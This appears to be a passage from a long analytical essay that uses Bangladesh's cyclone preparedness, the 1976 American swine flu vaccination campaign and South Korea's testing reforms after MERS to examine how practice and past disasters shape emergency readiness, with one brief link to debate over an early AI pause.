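The death counts are rough. For 1970, *Bay of Bengal’s October cyclones grow ‘less frequent, more intense’* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the official figure of 300,000, while *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) gives 500,000. For 1991, Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues estimated 67,226 in *Cyclone Aftermath*. They had found about half as many deaths on the island of Kutubdia as the government had, so they scaled down the national toll by the same ratio. For Cyclone Sidr in 2007,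 UNDRR, the UN's disaster agency, mentions 10,000 deaths or more. Even with the lowest figure for 1991 and the highest for 2007, deaths fell by 85%.

The figures for people affected are even less reliable. For Cyclone Amphan, ReliefWeb reports 10 million, but Khan of the UN Development Programme lists 1.1 million, so a death rate per person exposed would mean very little.

### From the forecast to the doorstep

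The Red Cross founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme in 1972, and Bangladesh's government took it on in 1973, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Capitalising on the Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP) to build community resilience*. The government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society have run it together since then.

A warning begins at the national Storm Warning Centre, where forecasters combine weather station readings with radar and satellite images and express the danger as a numbered signal. In the 1990s there were eleven signals. Number 3 meant gusts of 40 to 50 km/h, and the highest meant that the storm might cut off communications altogether. Forecasters still use the numbers, and they raised number 3 at the seaports in November 2026 (bdnews24, *Severe Cyclone Akvan triggers signal No. 3 at Bangladesh seaports*, 2026).

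The programme's staff pass the signal by radio to local officers and on to volunteers in each village. The volunteers raise up to three flags and go from house to house with megaphones and hand-cranked sirens. If the government advises people to leave, the volunteers help those who cannot easily walk to a shelter. After the cyclone, they give first aid and search for survivors. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022), whose lead author works for the programme, counts 3,801 village units of ten women and ten men each, or 76,020 volunteers in all. The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society's *Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP)* lists 203 employees.

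A typical shelter is a concrete building with an open ground floor and a first floor about 3.7 metres up, so the surge can pass underneath. Around 4,000 km of earth embankments also line the coast and the islands. Engineers began building them in the 1960s, largely to keep salt water off farmland.

The volunteers are unpaid, which keeps the most labour-intensive part of the system cheap. The government and foreign donors pay for most of the rest. The World Bank's *Bangladesh’s 50 years journey to climate resilience* describes one project that is building or repairing about 1,000 shelters and supporting the volunteers, and another for the embankments. BSS's *Govt strengthens disaster preparedness with early warning* (2026) reports that the disaster minister told parliament in July 2026 that a further project had supplied radios, megaphones, sirens and life jackets to 35 coastal subdistricts.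 The minister was answering a scripted question from a member of the ruling party, and a list of deliveries doesn't show that the equipment works. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues noted in 2012 that villagers could not always buy batteries for the megaphones.

The embankments seem to be the worst-maintained part. Rahman and Wahra report in *Managing Cyclones in Bangladesh* that several gave way before Amphan made landfall.

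### Why so many people died in 1991

By April 1991 the programme was almost twenty years old, and it worked as its founders had intended. Forecasters spotted the depression five days ahead, and volunteers began going from house to house on 27 April. The warning signal was less helpful than the volunteers, because on the afternoon of 28 April it was still at number 4, which meant gusts of no more than 61 km/h. The "great danger" signal came at ten the next morning, 14 hours before landfall.

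Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in the worst-hit districts about three months later. Nearly three-quarters of those interviewed had heard the warning, but at least three-quarters had not believed a major cyclone would hit them. They had some reason for doubt, because forecasters had issued great danger signals about once every two years since 1980, while the last big cyclones had struck Kutubdia in 1960 and the neighbouring island of Sandwip in 1970. Many people also thought April was too early for a major cyclone and the dry ground would soak up any surge. The air force and navy made the same mistake and lost aircraft and ships they had left unsecured.

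So people knew the warnings from frequent use, but most still did not believe them. Disbelief can't fully explain why so few people reached shelters, though, because the shelters had far too little room. The volunteers got more than 350,000 people, about 3% of the affected population, into 308 shelters. Chowdhury and colleagues examined 25 shelters and found that 23 were full. Of the other two, one had no usable road to it and one had been used as a toilet. In 11 of the unions (the smallest rural districts), another 75,000 people crowded into ordinary houses, schools and offices, and some climbed onto the roofs of latrines. Since the shelters filled up even though most people did not believe the warning, lack of space probably limited shelter use more than disbelief did.

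*Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* covered 1,123 people, though not a random sample. Nearly 22% of those who failed to reach a brick or concrete building died, and everyone who reached one survived. According to *Competing constructions of calamity*, the Bangladeshi government and press blamed irrational behaviour and the nation's limited means, while foreign accounts blamed the poverty that forced people to live in dangerous places. The evidence on shelters mostly supports the second view, because a family that believed the warning could still have had no safe building within reach.

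### What Bangladesh added afterwards

Alam (2026), in *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*, reports that shelter building sometimes stopped altogether and then revived after each severe cyclone. Bangladesh had 44 shelters in 1970 and about 2,500 in 2018. The average distance to a shelter has fallen from 4 km to about 1 km over three decades. After 1991, a technical committee recommended two-storey government offices in surge-prone areas so that people could take refuge upstairs.

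The volunteer corps more than tripled between the 1990s and 2022. It had six men for every woman in 1992 and now has equal numbers of each. The change may matter a good deal, because women and girls died 42% more often than men and boys in the 1991 survey, and many women waited for a male head of the family to decide whether to leave. Bangladesh passed a disaster management act in 2012.

Public trust seems to have risen too. Alam interviewed 362 heads of household aged 59 or over. Of these, 94% said they trusted the warnings, and 54% said they had trusted them in 1991. The size of the change is doubtful because the 1991 figure relies on thirty-year-old memories and Alam used a convenience sample. Behaviour changed less than trust. According to surveys, about 31% of people evacuated in 1991, 41% for Sidr in 2007, and 26% for Aila, a much weaker storm, in 2009. Alam gives two figures for Mora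 in 2017, 22% in one place and 61% in another.

### Odisha: 1999, Phailin and Fani

The Indian state of Odisha shows that people may learn little from a terrible first event. A cyclone there in 1971 killed at least 10,000 people. Another killed about 10,000 in October 1999, when the state still had only a couple of dozen cyclone shelters. The 1999 storm was much stronger, with winds of about 260 km/h, and more people lived in its path, so there may have been some progress despite the similar toll.

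Odisha responded differently to the 1999 cyclone, setting up a permanent disaster authority within months. The authority built hundreds of shelters and trained villagers to run them. Before Cyclone Phailin struck in October 2013, with winds of about 200 km/h, officials evacuated roughly a million people. Forty-four people died in Odisha, about half of them in river floods after the storm. Before Cyclone Fani struck in May 2019, officials evacuated about 1.2 million people, and 64 people died in the state.

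Moving a million people in a couple of days is good evidence that the organisation works. The death figures are weaker evidence, because the surge reached 5 to 6 metres in 1999 but only about 2.5 metres in Phailin in 2013 and 1.5 metres in Fani in 2019. Many of the people officials moved in those later cyclones would have survived at home, although nobody could have known beforehand which ones.

### Other reasons why deaths fell

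Severe cyclones in Bangladesh have killed fewer people since 1991 than in the 1960s, with a fall of anywhere from twofold to more than a hundredfold depending on which storms one compares. In the list that Haque and colleagues compiled in 2012, cyclones with winds above 200 km/h killed between about 8,000 and 20,000 people each in 1960, 1963 and 1965. After 1991, storms with winds of at least 200 km/h killed 170 people in 1994, 410 in 1997 and 4,234 in 2007. These comparisons are fairer than the usual claim of a hundredfold fall, which compares 2007 with 1970, the deadliest cyclone on record anywhere. The population nearly tripled between 1960 and 2007, so the risk to each person fell further than the totals did.

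Some of this could be luck in where the storms landed. The geographer Md. Tariqul Islam told BGU, the university in Lincoln where Islam teaches, that every severe cyclone since 1991 has come ashore either in India or at the Sundarbans, a huge mangrove forest that slows the wind. Islam expects many more deaths if one hits the central or eastern coast. Sidr and Amphan fit Islam's account of where the storms landed, but the cyclone of May 1997 does not. It hit the eastern coast near Chittagong with the same listed wind speed as the 1991 cyclone and killed a few hundred people. However, its surge was much lower than the one in 1991, which exceeded six metres and arrived on a full-moon tide.

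Higher evacuation rates seem unlikely to explain most of the fall in deaths between the 1991 and 2007 cyclones. The share of people who stayed behind fell from about 69% to 59%. If only those people died, and at the same rate in each storm, deaths would have fallen by about 16%, but they fell by 85% or more. This calculation is crude because the surveys covered different places, and evacuation could have had a much larger effect if the extra evacuees in 2007 were mostly people whom the surge would have drowned. A less deadly surge may well explain much of the remaining fall.

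General progress must also have helped. Bangladesh had one weather radar in 1970 and five in 2020, and by 2019 it had almost as many mobile phone subscriptions as people. Among the households that Alam interviewed, the share in brick or partly brick single-storey houses rose from 3% to 17%. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* credits better schooling, better health and falling poverty as well as the shelters. Average deaths per cyclone also fell worldwide between 1980 and 2009, according to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*.

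Two comparisons suggest that general progress does not fully explain the fall in deaths. Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths* summarises an investigation by The New Humanitarian, which found that Bangladesh had cut deaths surprisingly well for a country of its income and level of risk. The second comparison is with Myanmar, where Cyclone Nargis killed about 140,000 people in May 2008, six months after Sidr. Himal Southasian's *Bangladesh cyclone preparations* cites an expert who considered the two storms equally strong. Forecasters abroad had warned of Nargis days ahead, but the warning spread poorly, and Myanmar had no known network of cyclone shelters. Myanmar is fairly close to a Bangladesh without practice in responding to cyclones, although the two countries also differed in their governments and in the shape of the coast that each storm hit.

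No study has divided the long-term fall in deaths among these causes. Haque and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there was no scientific evidence on the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness campaigns, although they thought all of these had saved many lives. Studies of single storms provide better evidence. *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (1986) compared two islands hit by the same cyclone. The families studied lost 40% of their members on Urir Char, which had no shelters, and 3.4% on Sandwip, which had at least eight. With only two islands, a difference in height or in the surge could explain part of the gap. For the 1991 cyclone, Chowdhury and colleagues estimated that deaths in the places they surveyed would have been a fifth higher without the official shelters. They estimated that construction cost about $80 per death averted, assuming a full shelter in a very badly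 hit union and excluding upkeep.

There is strong evidence that shelters save lives in a high surge and that Bangladesh built many of them because of earlier disasters. How much of the total decline in deaths this explains remains a guess. It seems safe to attribute a substantial part of the decline to these shelters, but not nearly all of it.

### What use in almost every year does

Storms form over the Bay of Bengal so often that people use their warning systems regularly, which leaves the systems little time to decay. Between 1980 and 1991, 59 depressions formed over the bay, about five a year. At the end of October 2026, Cyclone Arnab headed for the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Cyclone Murasu struck the same state days later, as bdnews24 reported in *Cyclone Murasu makes landfall in Andhra Pradesh, uprooting trees and power poles* (2026), and Cyclone Akvan followed within three weeks.

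Everyday use also keeps shelters usable. In 1991 the newer shelters were in regular use as schools or Red Crescent offices, while one derelict shelter was so unpleasant that people avoided it even with a cyclone coming. Many shelters are now schools all year round, so teachers and parents have a reason to complain about a broken door long before a storm.

Drills give volunteers some practice between storms. Volunteers hold them regularly, according to the Asian Disaster Reduction Center (ADRC), and BSS's *CPP holds cyclone preparedness drill in Bhola to raise mass awareness* (2026) reports that several hundred people took part in one in June 2026. The practice also seems to carry over to somewhat different conditions. Alam and Chakraborty (2021) considered the evacuation in jeopardy when Amphan arrived during the COVID-19 epidemic, because people might fear infection in the shelters. More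 than 70,000 volunteers still went out, using megaphones and door-to-door visits "just as they practiced", as Eli of the American Red Cross put it, and over two million people evacuated.

Small storms also expose problems with evacuation without doing much harm. In Maheskhali, 10 of the 33 people Alam interviewed had gone to a shelter and returned home because it was full. Others described flooded roads, thefts from empty houses, animals they could not bring and a lack of privacy for women. A count of shelters would not reveal these problems, but officials can learn about them after almost any evacuation, even if the storm turns out not to be dangerous. The persistence of these complaints suggests that officials have been slow to act on them.

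Small storms cannot test how well preparations would work in a six-metre surge. An embankment may hold for years against ordinary tides and then fail, and people cannot learn from a half-full shelter what will happen when the whole village comes. Bangladesh has had no Category 4 landfall since Sidr in 2007. People in Alam's focus groups complained that forecasters had predicted surges that never came, much as people had in 1991. About 37% of those Alam interviewed stayed at home in the most recent severe cyclone, although roughly half of those who stayed had sturdy houses and may have been right to do so.

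Haque, Haider and colleagues worry that current volunteers, who did not live through the founding years, may lack the first generation's sense of mission. They call for frequent training and perhaps modest pay. Volunteers may also be getting less practice. The meteorologist Abul Kalam Mallik told Chowdhury that October cyclones in the Bay of Bengal have become less frequent since 1900, but that a larger share of them now become very severe.

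## The American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976

A country can go decades between influenza pandemics, so its health officials get far less practice than the cyclone volunteers of Bangladesh. In 1976 the United States government expected a swine flu pandemic and tried to vaccinate its whole population within months. The campaign reached more than 40 million people, but the vaccine turned out to have a rare and serious side effect. The pandemic never came, so officials practiced almost every part of a pandemic response except dealing with the disease itself.

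### The outbreak at Fort Dix

Recruits filled Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, in January 1976, and respiratory illness spread through the barracks. The state laboratory identified most of the viruses in the soldiers' samples as A/Victoria, the ordinary influenza strain of that winter, but could not identify a few. One recruit refused to go into hospital, joined an overnight hike and died on 4 February. By 13 February three laboratories had independently identified the unknown virus as swine influenza.

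Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 soldiers who fell seriously ill with swine flu, one of whom died. They estimate from blood tests that the virus infected about 230 recruits, though officials at the time thought it might have infected as many as 500. The last patient entered hospital on 9 February. Doctors then searched the surrounding area and found 301 people with the A/Victoria flu strain but no swine flu.

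Officials still had reasons to worry. The virus had passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. It resembled the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Many experts believed that pandemics occurred roughly once a decade, and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just argued in the New York Times that the next was due. He relied on an eleven-year cycle based on only three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968.

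Officials wanted to act quickly because the vaccine had come too late for most Americans in 1957 and 1968. The federal health agencies had held workshops since 1971 on how to respond better, and in 1976, for the first time, they found a new strain early enough to make vaccine for everybody. The earlier pandemics had not prepared them for a new strain that stopped spreading on its own.

### One decision to make the vaccine and use it

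The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the government commissioned from a political scientist and a doctor at Harvard, who interviewed most of the people involved. The government's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody told the others a number. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter in the room recalled that nobody answered.

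David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that fights epidemics, then wrote a memo to the president recommending that the government buy vaccine for the whole population and have states and private doctors give it, at a cost of $134 million. The manufacturers needed to know within about two weeks whether to make the vaccine, because they grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to lose their supply. The decision to give the vaccine could have waited, since injections would not start until the summer. Sencer combined the two decisions into a single "go or no go" with the manufacturers' deadline.

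Officials also described the danger in stronger terms as the message went up the hierarchy. In his memo, Sencer turned the committee's private odds into a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Sencer and a senior colleague, Donald Millar, later defended the campaign in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They say that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. This is hard to reconcile with the memo, which gives the 1918 death toll in the second item on its list of facts.

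On 24 March President Gerald Ford met leading scientists and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections and heard none, although one person there later regretted keeping quiet. Alexander had not been invited. That afternoon Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

The case for vaccinating at once was serious. People need about two weeks to develop immunity after an injection. CDC staff thought a national campaign would take two or three months once it started, while a pandemic strain could spread across the country in less than two months. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, supported Ford's plan in March, but by June he wanted to store the vaccine and train local volunteers who could vaccinate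 a whole area in a day or two if swine flu returned. One state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that six weeks would have been enough to vaccinate the whole state. The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast Americans could organise, and nobody found out who was right because the virus never returned.

Other countries chose intermediate policies. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, while Canadian health authorities aimed to vaccinate about half the population.

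In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but nobody had given Ford a numerical estimate that they could lower. Officials had also never said what evidence would change the plan, so it stayed the same after more than five months without a case.

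### The dispute over liability

The government also had reason to expect problems with liability for vaccine injuries. In 1974 an appeals court upheld a $200,000 award against the manufacturer Wyeth over a baby who caught polio after vaccination, because the company had not adequately warned of the risk. In January 1976, just before the outbreak, the CDC proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. Sencer and Millar recall that the proposal came back with a handwritten note, "This is not a problem." As with the missing buses in New Orleans, people inside the government knew about the weakness but could not get it fixed.

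In June the insurers refused to cover swine flu vaccine. They feared the legal fees of fighting a huge number of baseless claims more than they feared large awards. Without insurance the manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine, and by late July 100 million doses were stored in bulk. Congress showed little interest until early August, when an unknown illness killed several people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Tests ruled out swine flu within days, but by then the scare had prompted Congress to start work on a bill. Under the law Ford signed on 12 August, anyone who claimed an injury had to sue the federal government instead of the manufacturer.

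The law took effect on 1 October, so the campaign lost the whole summer. Sencer and Millar also think the dispute persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. A Gallup poll at the end of August found that 93% of Americans had heard of the campaign and 53% intended to get vaccinated. A poll for the CDC gave similar results, but these figures do not show whether the dispute had discouraged anyone from getting vaccinated.

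### Forty million vaccinations and a rare paralysis

Vaccination began on 1 October, for adults only, because trials had found that a single dose did not work well in children. On 11 October three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link between the vaccine and the deaths. Millar pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die shortly after a vaccination. The CDC could have explained this before the campaign, but officials had feared that it would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

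The scare did not stop the campaign. About 2.4 million people had the injection that week, and 6.4 million had it in the second week of November. A month later, with still no sign of an epidemic, the weekly figure had fallen to 2.3 million. The campaign vaccinated over 40 million civilians in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Minnesota vaccinated nearly two-thirds of its eligible adults and Houston only 10%. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that much of the difference depended on whether local health officials believed in the threat.

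In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes spreading paralysis. The doctor had just heard on a training tape that the syndrome might follow flu vaccination. The CDC showed no interest in a single case, but the state's immunisation officer found earlier reports in the medical literature. More cases soon turned up in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The CDC then surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found that vaccinated people seemed at greater risk. Officials could not state the risk on a consent form because it had not been measured, and there was no epidemic to justify it. They suspended the campaign on 16 December.

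By January 1977 the CDC's data suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome by eleven, to about 1 in 105,000, and that the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. A later paper, *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, gives about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, while the review *Guillain‐Barré syndrome* gives 4.9 to 5.9. Among 40 million vaccinated people, these rates would mean roughly 200 to 400 extra cases, and the 1977 estimate of the risk of death would mean about 20 deaths.

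Even this risk would not have ruled out the original plan if only deaths were counted. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of a similar one would mean about 1,200 expected deaths. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 107. This rough calculation leaves out survivors with lasting paralysis, and it uses the odds from March, which were much too high by December. It also compares vaccination with doing nothing, rather than with storing the vaccine. Stored vaccine would have harmed nobody unless swine flu appeared, and if Sabin was right about speed, it would have saved most of the same lives.

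### What Neustadt and Fineberg concluded

Manufacturers had combined the swine flu and A/Victoria vaccines in the doses meant for old and chronically ill people. When officials suspended the campaign, they also withdrew those people's protection against ordinary flu, and in late January 1977 A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home. Joseph Califano, who had then been health secretary for less than two weeks, held a televised meeting of experts, released the combined vaccine for high-risk groups and asked Neustadt and Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong.

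In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg rejected the popular theory that Ford had acted to win votes. Their main criticism was that officials decided more than they had to in March and made no preparations to reconsider. They also thought specialists had been overconfident about theories based on little evidence. They believed the government should have ordered the vaccine at once but made its use depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They wanted officials to publish the assumptions behind such a decision. In 1976 officials had wrongly assumed that one dose per person would be enough and that no liability law would be needed.

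Congress's auditors had already recommended fixed points for formal review. Sencer objected that there had been three reviews, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that only December's might count, because the first two took place without any agreement on what would justify a change. They admitted that they had the benefit of hindsight, but Alexander had asked at the time what would justify a change.

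### How much trust the campaign cost

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the campaign had little effect on the general public's attitude to vaccination, and that the effect might even prove positive, because millions of people had heard of flu injections for the first time. They added that nobody had good information on this. Polls showed fewer people intending to have the injection after mid-October, but those answers concerned only one vaccine, in a season without swine flu.

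They were much surer about the harm among doctors, journalists and members of Congress, who mostly remembered the campaign as a fiasco. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency reporters trusted. They expected the CDC to have less influence for some years, and feared that people would dismiss its next warning as another false alarm.

An early test came in January 1978, when a strain called Russian flu reached the United States. Califano asked for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a plan "from the same folks who brought us swine flu", and Congress had not approved the money by March, when Neustadt and Fineberg finished their research. Distrust was one obstacle, and another was that a House subcommittee was waiting for an overdue report on liability. About two-thirds of the states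 were willing to take part. The CDC seems to have lost authority for anything on the scale of the 1976 campaign, but a smaller, permanent flu programme had become easier to propose.

People may also refuse a vaccine because they see no threat, regardless of what they remember. In December 2002 the White House announced a plan to vaccinate half a million health workers against smallpox in case of a terrorist attack. Only 38,257 received the vaccine before the campaign ended the next year. Several hospitals declined to take part, partly because they doubted an attack was likely and partly because the live virus in the vaccine could infect their patients.

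The events of 1976 therefore give some support to Bostrom's worry about an early AI pause, that the public will be less willing to accept later action if the hazard does not arrive. But much of the damage came from choices that early action did not require, such as promising vaccine for everyone and having President Ford announce it in an election year. Sencer and Millar came to regard Ford's prominent role as a mistake. They still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and they put the campaign's direct cost at $137 million, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

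### What officials used in 2009

The lessons of 1976 lasted better than some of the equipment and staff. Neustadt and Fineberg's study became a teaching case at Harvard's school of government, and a former student recalled it in The Hedgehog Review (2020) as perhaps the most memorable in the core curriculum. But by 2006 the Army laboratory that had tested thousands of blood samples from Fort Dix no longer did public health work, and Gaydos and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily repeat its effort.

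In 2009 another influenza virus of swine origin did cause a pandemic. That June, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* discussed whether the government would repeat the mistakes of 1976. The clearest evidence that officials had learned from them is how they monitored side effects. In 1976 the discovery of a risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome had depended partly on a training tape and a persistent state official. According to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, that risk led to closer surveillance during the new campaign. Researchers in seven European countries looked for the syndrome using a common protocol and analysed 303 cases, 99 of them in vaccinated people. Vaccination seemed to multiply the risk by 3.5, but the estimate fell to 1.9 once they allowed for the time of year and for doctors' reluctance to vaccinate people who had already had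 the syndrome. Other surveillance found only 1 to 1.6 cases per million doses.

In May 2009, American officials paid for bulk vaccine and trials, but this time they left the decision whether to vaccinate until later. Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended separating the two decisions, although the similarity does not prove that officials took the idea from them. This was an easy test of the method, because the virus kept spreading and officials never had to decide whether to leave the vaccine unused.

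The 2009 pandemic was milder than many had feared, and it brought a backlash of its own. Two Canadian doctors quoted in Inside Story, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the alarm on the World Health Organization's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They said the organisation had dropped severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. If they were right, it had repeated a mistake that Neustadt and Fineberg found in 1976, when officials failed to distinguish how far a virus might spread from how many people it might kill. Before 1976, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American planning mostly began after a new virus appeared. Planning ahead saves time, but a plan written for a severe pandemic can commit officials to a large response before they know how dangerous the virus is.

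## South Korea after MERS and Ontario after SARS

American officials prepared in 1976 for a pandemic that never came, but South Korea and the Canadian province of Ontario had real outbreaks to learn from. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) reached Ontario in 2003, and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) reached South Korea in 2015. Coronaviruses cause both diseases, and both outbreaks spread mainly inside hospitals. Each place then held a thorough public inquiry. When COVID-19, also caused by a coronavirus, arrived in January 2020, South Korea could test 20,000 people a day within three weeks. But Ontario's emergency stockpile had no usable N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out very small particles.

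### The MERS outbreak of 2015

A 68-year-old businessman returned to South Korea from the Middle East in May 2015 and fell ill about a week later. Doctors took nine days to diagnose MERS, at the fourth medical facility he visited, and the virus had already spread at the first three, according to *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak*. *Preventive Behavioral Responses to the 2015 Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Outbreak* reports a final toll of 186 cases and 38 deaths, with 16,693 people quarantined. Five patients infected 153 of the 186, and one of them infected 85.

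Koreans could go straight to the emergency department of a large hospital without a referral, and hospitals saved money by putting several beds in each room. *Risk of transmission via medical employees and importance of routine infection-prevention policy* attributes much of the spread of MERS to these practices. Of the people infected, 44% were patients, 38% were relatives or visitors, and 17% were staff, according to *The Spatial Allocation of Hospitals With Negative Pressure Isolation Rooms in Korea*.

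At first the government did not tell the public which hospitals had MERS patients, so people could not avoid them. *Effect of Information Disclosure Policy on Control of Infectious Disease* found that newly confirmed cases fell by about 0.7 a day after the government published a list of these hospitals. Publishing the list probably helped, but officials also opened testing to 45 more laboratories and hospitals in early June, so the list may not explain the whole decline.

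South Korea's testing was too slow during the 2015 MERS outbreak. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), who all work at the national disease agency, report in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* that the agency did every MERS test itself at first. Regional public laboratories joined on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. No MERS kit had official approval, so the hospitals had to use kits sold only for research and spend time finding out which were accurate.

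Before MERS, South Korea already had a national plan that set out what to do in each phase of an outbreak, and its disease agency had had a crisis division since 2007, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. In July 2015 the National Assembly set up a special committee, which held nine hearings, questioned hospital directors and doctors, and called for state auditors to investigate.

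### What South Korea changed

The reform that mattered most in 2020 concerned unapproved test kits. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of American and South Korean policy, traces it to a meeting on 1 July 2015, where medical experts asked for a rule like one in the United States that lets officials clear unapproved products in an emergency. The government added two clauses to its medical device regulations that let the drug safety ministry clear a kit at the disease agency's request. The clauses do not cover drugs or vaccines.

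The National Assembly also rewrote much of the infectious disease law (Shin and Ki, 2026, *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*). The government now had to publish where patients had been, how they had travelled and which hospitals they had visited. The health ministry could appoint 30 outbreak investigators, and each local government could have two. People in quarantine could get paid leave, and police could escort anyone who refused to isolate. The disease agency gained a 24-hour operations centre but still answered to the health ministry.

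Hospitals that treated infectious patients could claim compensation for their losses. According to *Comparison of the efficacy of COVID-19 responses*, the emergency department of every top-level hospital also got staff trained for outbreaks of highly infectious disease and isolation rooms whose low air pressure stops contaminated air from drifting out.

Officials had practice using some of these powers before 2020. They first used the emergency approval rule in August 2016, for Zika and MERS kits, and took about 60 days to get Zika testing running in private laboratories. MERS entered the country again in 2018, and *The Korean 3T Practice* partly credits the new investigation system with containing it.

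On 17 December 2019, two dozen specialists held a tabletop exercise about a family who catch an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China, and worked out a procedure for identifying the pathogen. The Japan Times (2020) reports one participant's view that the exercise led directly to tools South Korea used less than a month later. *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea* (Hwang, 2020) also lists the exercise first. The scenario closely resembled what happened. However, the country's disease control agency also had World Health Organization guidelines to work from and would probably have had a test soon without the exercise, which may have saved some days.

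### Testing in early 2020

South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January and its second on 24 January. The disease agency immediately gave its test method to the regional laboratories, which could test up to 2,000 people a day. On 27 January officials met more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's railway station and, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, promised them fast approval. They called for applications the next day and published the agency's method for manufacturers to consult on 29 January. The drug safety ministry approved the first kit on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had trained their staff, passed a proficiency test and begun testing, which raised the national capacity to 20,000 a day.

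South Korea's 31st case came on 18 February, in a patient linked to the Shincheonji church in Daegu. Two days later, officials began testing about 9,000 church members. New cases peaked at 851 on 3 March (Brookings, 2021) and stayed below 100 a day from mid-March to mid-August. By 28 March South Korea had tested 369,530 people and confirmed 9,645 cases, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*. No country had done more tests at that point. In 2015, laboratories did 44,768 MERS tests over more than seven months.

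Preparing private laboratories took 60 days for Zika and 10 for COVID-19, which is the best evidence that practice helped. Park and colleagues explain that both tests detect a virus's genetic material by the same method, so officials could reuse the procedures for approving kits and choosing laboratories. They expect preparation to take longer for a pathogen that needs a different kind of test, or in a country with no kit manufacturers of its own. The greater urgency of COVID-19 must also account for some of the difference, since South Korea had only 14 Zika cases between March and October 2016.

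Hospitals did not start testing any sooner in 2020, though. They joined 18 days after the first confirmed COVID-19 case, compared with 17 days after the first MERS case. But in 2020 they had approved kits and proven staff, and they were ready before the big outbreak rather than in the middle of it. The reforms explain the kits and staff, but the timing was partly luck, because the first 30 patients did not set off anything like the outbreak in Daegu. If one of them had infected as many people as the worst MERS patient did, South Korea might have faced a large outbreak with only 2,000 tests a day.

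An emergency approval rule did not guarantee enough tests. The United States had such a rule from 2004, but by 25 February 2020 it had tested only 425 cases, while South Korea had tested over 35,000. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* attributes the gap to the countries' earlier emergencies. The United States wrote its rule after the anthrax letters of 2001, when the problem was getting drugs to people quickly, and South Korea wrote its rule after the MERS outbreak, in which undiagnosed patients infected others. This seems a plausible part of the explanation, but comparing the countries on that date exaggerates the gap, because South Korea already had a large known outbreak to test.

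### What went less well in South Korea

The reforms that needed buildings and beds had made less progress. *COVID-19 in South Korea*, written early in the pandemic, reports that the country had not built the specialised infectious disease hospitals and that the disease agency was still not independent. The agency gained independence only after a second wave of cases in August 2020. As during MERS, there were far too few beds and health workers for the number of patients, according to *Topic Modeling of Nursing Issues in the Media*.

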